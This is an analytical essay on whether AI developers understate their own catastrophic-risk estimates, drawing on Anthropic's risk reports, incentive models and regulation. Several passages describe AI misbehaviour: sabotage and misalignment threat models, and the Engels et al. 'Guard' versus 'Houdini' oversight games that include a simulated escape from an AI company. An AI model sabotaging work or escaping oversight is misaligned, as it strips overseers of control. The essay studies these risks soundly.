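# Do AI developers understate their own estimates of catastrophic risk?

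## Self-reported risk estimates and what it means to understate one

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems assess whether those systems could lead to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of such risks from its own systems and activities. Developers have an interest in low figures, because high ones can reduce their income and limit what they are free to do, and people disagree about whether that interest pushes the published figures down. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes more of this material than its competitors do. Most of the evidence on AI therefore comes from one firm, and what is true of Anthropic may not be true of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

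In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would sabotage important work "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the corresponding rating to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger had been one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low risk from the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025.

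These figures cannot show whether the company publishes one belief and holds another, because they are answers to different questions.

### What a risk estimate has to specify

A *risk estimate*, in the strict sense, is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a defined catastrophe happens within a defined period. An honest person's estimate will change if the catastrophe, the system, the period or the assumed safeguards change.

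These sources refer to different harms. Hubinger was talking about extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its *threat model* for sabotage (a threat model is a described route by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe) concerns a more indirect harm, a large rise in the likelihood of some other catastrophe. A footnote defines "large" as a proportional increase of 50% or more. If the other catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening, a 50% increase would raise it to 15%.

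Which systems an estimate covers matters at least as much. The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" as they stood on July 15, before Anthropic released Opus 5. Hubinger's figure covers whatever anyone builds in the next ten years. A person can believe without contradiction that this year's models are nearly harmless and that their successors will be deadly.

People often leave out the period a risk estimate covers. The summary table of the February report gives no period for its ratings. A person who sees a steady 1% chance of disaster each year should also report almost 10% for the decade. Units of time can mislead even when the number looks precise. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites two American safety limits: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear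 reactors. Although the aircraft number is ten times smaller, a machine that ran around the clock at that hourly rate would have about an 8% chance of a fatal event in a year.

*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a system from causing or enabling harm, such as filters, monitoring and access limits. A risk estimate that assumes safeguards are in place will be lower than one for the same model without them, and its accuracy will depend on how well the estimator knows whether they work. Anthropic's ratings take safeguards into account. For chemical and biological weapons, its February report separately discusses a model with full protections and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with lighter ones.

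Finally, a developer has to say which kind of risk it is estimating. Anthropic distinguishes *marginal risk*, the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already impose, from *absolute risk*, the risk if every developer had systems and practices like its own. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak filters, and an attacker needs only one model. Withdrawing any one model would barely reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the absolute risk is high.

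Anthropic may still have understated the risk. We could restate Hubinger's figure for a single model over a single year, but we couldn't tell whether it still exceeds "very low", because that phrase has no number attached.

### Thresholds, words and the occasional number

Developers mostly report risk in one of two ways, and neither produces a probability.

One way to assess risk is to test a model's capabilities against a *threshold*, a level at which a law or company policy requires some action. In February, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a scheme ought to work. A company first decides the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. It then picks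 a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a test score, and another for the strength of its safeguards. If the score reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching one, and the company should be able to explain why that pairing keeps the remaining risk under the limit.

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, and every one got less than 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. The frameworks often use terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. So when a company announces that a model has stayed below its threshold, readers can't tell how much risk the threshold allows. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues think could let standards slip across the industry at once.

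The other common form is the *verbal rating*, a risk level in words with no number attached. Developers tend to explain one such phrase with another. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's own explanation that "very low but not negligible" means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. To know how low "very low" is, a reader would still need to know what "significant" means.

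The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its overall rating of misalignment risk on eight claims. Misalignment here means AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend. According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in the covered models. It splits most of that harm among three types of misalignment: the type it already knows about, an unknown type that shows up everywhere, and an unknown type that shows up only in certain contexts. It then factors the harm from each type into three terms, which are roughly whether the misalignment exists, whether it would lead to catastrophic harm, and whether safeguards would fail to stop it.

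This is set up as a calculation, but Anthropic gives the terms in words, so they can't be multiplied. For known misalignment, the existence term is "high" because the company has seen examples, and the other two are "low". The product is at most 1% if "low" means one in ten, and at most 0.01% if it means one in a hundred. Two readers could therefore accept every claim in the section and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

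By far the rarest form of self-reported risk estimate is a stated probability for a defined catastrophe, and the well-known figures come from individuals speaking for themselves. These figures may also mean less than they seem to because, as Axios points out, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

### The Compton constant

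Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the *Compton constant*, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Compton and his colleagues are supposed to have estimated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and to have supported the test because the chance was small enough.

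The term comes from the paper by Engels and colleagues, of whom Tegmark is one, and the paper is mostly about something else. It deals with oversight, in which a weaker AI system that people trust checks a stronger one that they do not. Engels and colleagues treated this as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" and had language models play four versions of it. From the win rates they gave each model a score of the sort chess players have. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

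P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

People might also oversee in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and Engels and colleagues searched for the number of stages that made the product largest. With a final system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company. A judge guessing at random in the debate game would succeed 50% of the time. The researchers caution that the games are simple and that a model role-playing an escape is doing something very different from escaping.

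Engels and colleagues mention the Compton constant only in their conclusion, under future directions. They suggest that running the same analysis in realistic settings would give an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes control, and that any progress towards such an estimate would be valuable. They ask nothing of companies, but Tegmark, in public remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, said that firms building superintelligence must calculate the constant: "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He puts it at 90% himself, and wants several companies to calculate it by an agreed method because he thinks a shared result would create the political pressure to act on it.

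The proposal has an obvious attraction, which is that outsiders can compare and criticise numbers in a way they cannot criticise "very low". It leaves plenty open all the same. A single probability says nothing about how often the risk recurs, and Engels and colleagues supply a formula for this. If each exposure carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, and exposures come at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

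t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 1%, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in about 69 years at one exposure a year, and in under six years at one a month. The Compton constant also concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built, whereas risk reports mainly assess existing models. A company could sincerely publish an alarming Compton constant and a "very low" risk rating for its current products on the same day.

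Even Compton's original estimate is uncertain. Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal and give his estimate as less than 3 in 100,000, while dev.ua repeats a figure from the Guardian of slightly under 1 in 3 million, about ninety times smaller.

### Low compared with what?

Nobody can check a developer's estimate against the true risk, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency. Even if one did happen, that would not prove that an earlier estimate of 1% was wrong. The estimate can only be compared with other people's estimates. A developer *understates* a risk when it reports a lower figure than equally informed people with no stake in the answer would reach from the same evidence. If such people would say 1% and the company says 0.2%, it has understated the risk fivefold, even if the true risk is 0.1%.

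The benchmark assumes equally informed reviewers, and actual reviews fall well short of it. METR assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they were not as well informed as Anthropic. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. They also state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review, and they expect different terms in future.

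Even fully informed, disinterested experts would disagree about the risk. Engels and colleagues note that published guesses about the likelihood of losing control of AI range from negligible (Yann LeCun) to the most likely outcome (Geoffrey Hinton). A developer could give an estimate within that range that is still lower than its own evidence warrants.

The phrase "the same evidence" is another weakness in the definition. If a company chooses not to run a test that might give worrying results, the panel has no result to review, and the company's low estimate does not count as understated.

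A figure can come out low for at least five reasons:

| Source of the low figure | Example | Does it need a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The analysts settle on 2% and the company publishes 0.1%. | Yes |
| Slanted choice | A team can defend two ways of running a test and reports the one with the lower result. | Yes |
| Self-deception | Staff hunt for mistakes in every alarming result and accept reassuring ones at first sight. | Yes, though they do not notice it |
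| Selection of who reports | Researchers who put the risk at 10% resign, and those who stay sincerely put it at 1%. | Not in the people who make the estimate |
| Honest error | A company counts on a filter that, unknown to it, is switched off. | No |

The last example is real. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, and that 133 million exchanges passed through in that time. According to a Russian account, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an internal setting meant for employees had disabled both the blocking and the logging, so the company's monitoring systems had nothing to check. Anthropic's February risk report did not consider those platforms. The company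 later searched the conversations, found no clear malicious use, and revised its February assessment for the worse. It also concluded that other, unknown problems had become more likely.

This probably doesn't count as understatement if a disinterested panel in February would have had the same documents and missed the same gap. It does count if the panel would have asked which traffic bypassed the filters. Honest errors bias estimates on average only if they lean one way, and there is some reason to think that errors about safeguards do, because a company that credits itself with a protection it lacks will always estimate its risk too low.

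It is harder to blame anyone for low estimates that result from selection. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A company that keeps losing such people will end up with lower estimates even if nobody understates their own. But Hubinger, who shares much of Coxon's alarm, was still leading his team when he publicly backed him.

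A single low report therefore proves little. The question is whether developers' own estimates are low on average, by how much, and whether the gap depends on the consequences of reporting a high figure. The size matters because understating a risk by a tenth would rarely change a decision, while understating it a hundredfold could bring a system's estimated risk below almost any limit. The dependence on consequences matters most for proposals to make companies submit numbers. Lies, slanted choices and self-deception should all increase as a high figure does the company more harm, whereas an unnoticed fault in a filter is just as likely either way. If the gap comes mostly from motive, a regulator who penalizes high numbers will get lower numbers, whether or not the systems become safer.

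## The case that developers understate: what a high figure costs the firm

The suspicion that developers understate their risks rests on four premises. A high figure hurts the firm that reports it, most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, nobody can check the figure soon, and the firm runs the process that produces it. If all four are true, a firm gains by understating its estimate and rarely suffers for it. That wouldn't prove that any firm has done so, but it would be a reason to doubt a low figure before looking at how the firm reached it.

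### What a high figure costs

Most obviously, a high risk estimate can delay a release. A developer that finds its new model too dangerous to release must hold it back or spend months building safeguards while its competitors keep selling theirs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher (2026) quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies.

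Experts outside the companies also take this pressure seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems to get ahead, tied for the highest average severity. If nobody takes new precautions, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of leading within five years to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These are opinions, and the panel didn't consider whether racing makes companies misreport risk.

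How much a high figure harms a developer depends on what it describes. Amodei's 25% concerns AI in general and delays no product. Saying that the model now on sale has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would harm his company much more. Companies that sell shares to the public even have a legal reason to emphasize dangers in their prospectuses. The premise that high figures harm the firm is strongest for figures in risk reports and weakest for those in interviews.

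Reporting a high risk has smaller regulatory consequences than one might expect, at least in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It doesn't bar a company from releasing a model just because the company reported a high risk. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

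A prosecutor would struggle to use California's rule against a company that shaded its estimate downward. If the company's analysts can defend any figure from 0.5% to 3%, reporting 0.9% is probably reasonable. A phrase such as "very low" is even harder to prove false.

European rules come closer to tying consequences to the risk estimate itself. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, though each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

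Companies can also reduce their legal exposure by promising less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. The framework defines tiers of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy that the law does not enforce. Gallagher interprets this as an attempt to minimise commitments. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised the same approach, which is a problem for any law that punishes companies for breaking promises they choose themselves.

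Experimental evidence suggests that being honest about risk can increase the damages a firm has to pay in court. In an actual case in 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The award was so large partly because the company had analysed the risk of fires and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. Chrysler had calculated that a better latch would cost $100,000 in tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and had judged that the defect posed no significant risk. Courts later cut the first award to about $1.1 billion and overturned the second.

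In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors were punishing a company's decision or its analysis. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each considered a similar car accident, but the versions differed in whether the manufacturer had carried out a risk analysis and in what kind. Under the usual test of negligence, a sound analysis showing that a safety improvement would cost more than it was worth should have helped the defendant. Instead, the mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis. They also punished a company more if it had put a higher value on human life, apparently because they used that value as a starting point for the award. In a later experiment, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, though the size of the award varied with how the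 analysis was presented at trial.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the result but not all of Viscusi's explanation. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he points out that some jurors may be making a mistake about risk, while others may simply believe that a company shouldn't let people die to save a few dollars per car. Better instructions might correct the mistake but wouldn't change the belief. He also warns that simulations of this kind can show that a bias exists but can't measure how large it is in real trials.

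Applying this to AI takes some guesswork. The mock jurors punished manufacturers that had studied a danger and left it in place, so a developer that published a high figure and then added safeguards might look good in court. But a written analysis can still hurt the firm that wrote it, and the easiest response is to write less. General Motors may have responded this way. In 2014 it recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, and nobody had explained why it had paid so little attention to safety. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) suggests that the company had learned from being punished earlier for doing a detailed safety study. This is a hypothesis about one company, but it fits the experiments. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) proposes legal protection for companies' product risk analyses.

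An AI developer that avoided analysis for this reason wouldn't be understating its risk, but the public would know less than if it had published a deliberately low figure.

Lawsuits can also lower a company's share price. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes a study of 29 product liability suits. Defendants' shares fell relative to those of similar firms after awards against them, and also when newspapers reported that suits were pending. Those suits alleged injuries that had already happened, though, and there is much less evidence about how customers or investors react to a high estimate of a harm that hasn't happened.

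### Other people's losses

Economists call a firm *judgment-proof* when its possible liabilities exceed its assets, because a court can't take more than the firm has. A developer worth $200 billion would lose the same amount in a disaster that cost $200 billion as in one that cost $5 trillion, so the difference doesn't enter its calculations. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists this and the hope of a government bailout among the distortions that can make firms too careless. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so his conclusion suits his employer, but the point about limited assets is standard economics.

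Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt bystanders. Customers who think a product is dangerous can take their business elsewhere or pay less for it. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the company whose model helped the attacker, so the market would provide very little discipline.

The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw a similar mismatch, judging AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments and standards bodies to be the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard and note that it is common, since engineers are rarely the people who drive over a bridge most often. Other industries have had the same problem, and some have managed it with rules and inspections. The premise that developers are less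 exposed than others is easy to accept for most catastrophes, but harder to accept for human extinction, which would kill the developers too.

### A figure nobody can check soon

Suppose the true risk of catastrophe from a company's systems is 2% a year and the company reports 0.9%. Five years without a catastrophe would hardly favour one figure over the other, though the company will say that its figure has held up. The chance of five such years is about 96% if the company is right and about 90% if the true risk is 2%. It would take roughly 200 years without a catastrophe before the record was ten times likelier on the company's figure than on the true one, and the models would be long out of use by then.

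Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company can't settle whether a risk is high or low despite trying, an outsider will have trouble proving that the company described it wrongly.

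The inputs to an estimate are easier to check than the estimate itself. Someone can find out whether a filter was running or a test took place, as the discovery of Anthropic's disabled filters showed. These checks limit how far a company can move its figure without being caught, but only if an outsider has access.

At present, outsiders mostly don't check companies' safety claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach with independent ways to check those claims. Gallagher points out that the laws passed since then leave the content of safety frameworks and the checking to the companies.

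The developer therefore chooses the tests, the assumptions and the wording, and it usually decides whether its own rule applies. Three cases that Gallagher describes turned on this last decision:

- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
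- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity capability, which under its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. The company said that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability.
- Google released an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. It said at first that its evaluation of the older model covered the new release, and later that it had run additional tests.

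These companies broke or stretched rules about safeguards. None of them reported a false probability, but their conduct shows that a developer can settle a doubtful question in its own favour before anyone else has a say. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on the same test, just under the 50% limit. That is suggestive, but one score near a limit could easily be chance or an honest improvement. If dozens of companies reported figures just below the limit, the pattern would be much harder to explain innocently.

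### A worked example

Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a model. A catastrophe would cost the world $5 trillion, but the developer can lose at most the $200 billion it owns. A rule forbids release if the risk of catastrophe is 1% or more, and the developer's analysts privately put it at 2%.

If the developer reports 2%, it can't release the model and earns nothing. If it reports 0.9%, it earns $10 billion and takes on an expected loss of 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, for an expected net gain of $6 billion. The expected loss to society is 2% of $5 trillion, or $100 billion.

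A fine could remove this gain. Write p for the true risk and d for the chance that someone detects the false report. The developer gains 10 − 200p billion dollars by shading, so the fine has to exceed

(10 − 200p) / d billion dollars.

With p at 2% and d at 10%, that is $60 billion.

| True risk | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Developer's gain from reporting 0.9% | Fine needed if detection is 10% likely |
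|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2bn | $50bn | $8bn | $80bn |
| 2% | $4bn | $100bn | $6bn | $60bn |
| 3% | $6bn | $150bn | $4bn | $40bn |
| 4% | $8bn | $200bn | $2bn | $20bn |
| 5% | $10bn | $250bn | nothing | none |

Above 5%, the developer would keep the model off the market in its own interest, so it has a motive to understate the risk only when its estimate is between 1% and 5%. The gain is largest just above the 1% limit, where the lie needed is also smallest. A company whose analysts estimate 1.1% would gain nearly $8 billion by reporting 0.9%, a difference well within what honest people could disagree about.

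Existing penalties are tiny by comparison. With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs the developer $100,000 on average. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or $60 million on average. That is a hundredth of the gain at a true risk of 2%. Offsetting that gain would take a $60 billion fine, which no American or European regulator is likely to impose for a wrong estimate. Better detection would help more, because a 50% chance of detection would cut the necessary fine to $12 billion.

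The example leaves out some things that would keep a real company honest. Customers and investors might punish a company caught lying far more than a court would, and if that cut its value by $60 billion, the state wouldn't need to fine it at all. Employees might refuse to sign the report or might leak the original. The example also assumes that the company knows its true risk. The 2% would be uncertain, and a company could persuade itself that the figure was 0.9% without anyone feeling they had lied.

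### Developers would die too

The most natural objection is that an AI company's staff should want to estimate the risk accurately, because a system that killed everyone would also kill them and their children.

This objection doesn't work for smaller catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000, so a company with 5,000 employees could expect to lose one or none of them. The objection is stronger for extinction. Viscusi's work uses a value of about $9 million for a statistical life, based on what people's choices imply they would pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, the lives of 5,000 employees are worth $45 billion. If we add this to the developer's possible loss in the example above, it would refuse to release at a risk of roughly 4.1% instead of 5%. If each employee also counts three relatives, the threshold falls to about 2.6%.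 Employees' fear for themselves and their families narrows the range of risks that the company has a motive to understate, but doesn't eliminate it.

Even slight concern for strangers would remove a company's motive to understate the risk of extinction. The motive disappears once the company's possible loss reaches $1 trillion, and extinction would be that large a loss if the company gave each stranger's life about one ninety-thousandth of the weight of an employee's. Hardly anyone values strangers less than that. So the objection is strong against the claim that developers knowingly risk extinction for profit and hide the odds.

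But people at these companies, including Hubinger, believe that AI might cause extinction and still go on building it. A common explanation is that someone else would build it anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race of this kind in which a disaster is equally bad for every team.

Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team's payoff is 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 a team is just as happy for a rival to win, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

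Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and finish first, which is worth about s − Δ. It holds back only if the first is at least as large, so the leader can't afford a safety level above

s = Δ / e,

or 1 if that is smaller. If the lead is 0.1 and each team values a rival's safe victory at half its own (e = 0.5), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams barely mind losing (e = 0.1), the leader can be perfectly safe.

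In the race modelled by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, every team knows the odds of a disaster that would kill them all, and they still race. Adding teams increases the danger because the leader's advantage over the next team tends to shrink. The danger in the model also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which is a problem for proposals that companies publish detailed assessments of their models.

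The model is very simple, and nobody in it reports a risk to anyone. It only partly answers the objection, by showing why people who would die in a disaster may still accept a large chance of one. People who accepted that chance would want to know the true figure, but they wouldn't necessarily want a regulator to know it. They might even think it responsible to understate the figure, if they believed that pausing their own work would give the lead to someone more reckless.

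### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Without the rule, the developer in the example would release its model at a 2% risk and have no reason to hide that figure from the regulator. Anthropic once imposed a similar rule on itself. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to delay a model's development or release if the model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, announced on 24 February 2026.

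Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. One of his reasons closely resembles the argument that developers understate risk. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds, for more dangerous biological and chemical capabilities and for automated AI research, within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers once they did, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could therefore be extremely damaging to the company and, he thought, would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track.

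Karnofsky adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He has an interest in both statements. He wanted to change the policy, and the pressure was an argument for changing it, while the reassurance protects the company's earlier assessments. Still, it is unusual for a senior employee to say publicly that his firm's risk assessment was under pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists the incentive not to declare thresholds crossed among the justifications given for rewriting the policy, but this doesn't independently confirm that the pressure was real.

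In May 2025 the company declared that it could no longer rule out a serious risk, and turned on stronger protections. These were expensive and annoyed some customers, but they were achievable. Karnofsky says the distortion began when the company looked ahead to requirements it couldn't meet. The example would predict this, since a developer that can comply at moderate cost gains little by understating the risk. This is a rough comparison based on a single case, reported by a participant.

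Karnofsky expects it to be easier to be honest in risk reports now that certain conclusions no longer bring "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences". The evidence for this is thin so far. Anthropic raised its sabotage rating in August, six months after the policy rewrite, but this may be because it felt freer to report bad news or because its models had become more dangerous. Nobody has rated the same models under both policies, which would help separate the two explanations.

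The rewrite also left most of the consequences of a bad rating in place. A bad rating can still embarrass the company, worry customers and be shown to a jury. Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain its reasoning in a risk report, compare its safeguards with those of competitors and say what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are lighter than a pause, but a company would prefer to avoid them.

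In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a pledge a company can rewrite whenever it likes was never a commitment. Another was astonished that people could discuss the policy change at length without mentioning how rich Anthropic's leaders stood to become. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. If these critics are right, a high rating never had the consequence Karnofsky feared, because the company would have changed the policy first. But changing it at that moment would have been humiliating, and fear of that humiliation could also have distorted the ratings.

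Karnofsky proposes instead that companies describe their risk plainly and that outsiders compare the reports and press for better ones. He hopes regulation will follow. If it does, and a high rating again means a company has to stop, the pressure he wanted to remove will return, and the company won't be able to rewrite the rule that creates it.

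## The case that developers overstate the danger

Many people who distrust AI companies suspect them of exaggerating the danger, because frightening estimates can benefit the companies financially. On this view, the warnings advertise the product, lead to regulation that hurts competitors, slow an extremely expensive race among developers, or protect the company from lawsuits.

### Who might gain from alarm

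The marketing argument is that developers benefit from calling their AI dangerous because danger implies power. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a rebuttal titled *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), paraphrases it as the claim that a system clever enough to wipe out humanity should be able to handle a company's paperwork. There is some truth in this link. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, as saying that the abilities that could help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help make vaccines. It also reports that some in Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of overhyping the risks to boost his company's reputation and business. Amodei replied that some of his claims can already be verified and that for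 the rest "we're calling it as best we can".

A subtler version of this argument comes from The State of AI, a small commentary site, which says Anthropic's talk of extinction has for years been a cheap way to distinguish its products from those of less careful competitors.

Alexander thinks the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. If the public believes that AI is deadly, governments may allow only a few large companies to build it. Even milder rules could help those companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $20 million annual safety programme would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of this strategy in October 2025. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that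 some see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to "shut out the competition".

The laws described earlier don't fit this theory well. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers such as Anthropic, not on start-ups. Limits on models that anyone can download would fit better, because they would hurt companies that give their models away. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that the leading Western developers favour outside governance, while supporters of openly released models are far less keen. But the people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called the worries "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies.

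The third theory became popular after Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to "pace the frontier". The Breakthrough Journal describes a view that such calls come from a wish to cut the huge sums companies have spent on a race that nobody can win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, because the others gain as much as before from speeding up. A lab that feared catastrophe and a lab that was tired of spending would therefore both ask for a common rule and keep racing until they got one, which makes the theory hard to test against the companies' behaviour. Geoffrey Irving,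 who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees that coordination is the main obstacle and thinks that companies could just stop.

Warnings alone would also be a poor way to slow competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which even a limited AI disaster barely changes the pressure to deploy first, unless it leads to new liability rules or otherwise changes what the winner gets. A company that wanted to slow its rivals would have to frighten governments into acting.

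### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" before the decade ends, and his posts drew more than 110 million views. The next day Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, gave his own estimate of over 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

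Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, so many people called Hubinger's post either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", as Axios put it. The marketing explanation is weak here, because companies advertising a powerful product don't usually admit that they have no plan for controlling later versions.

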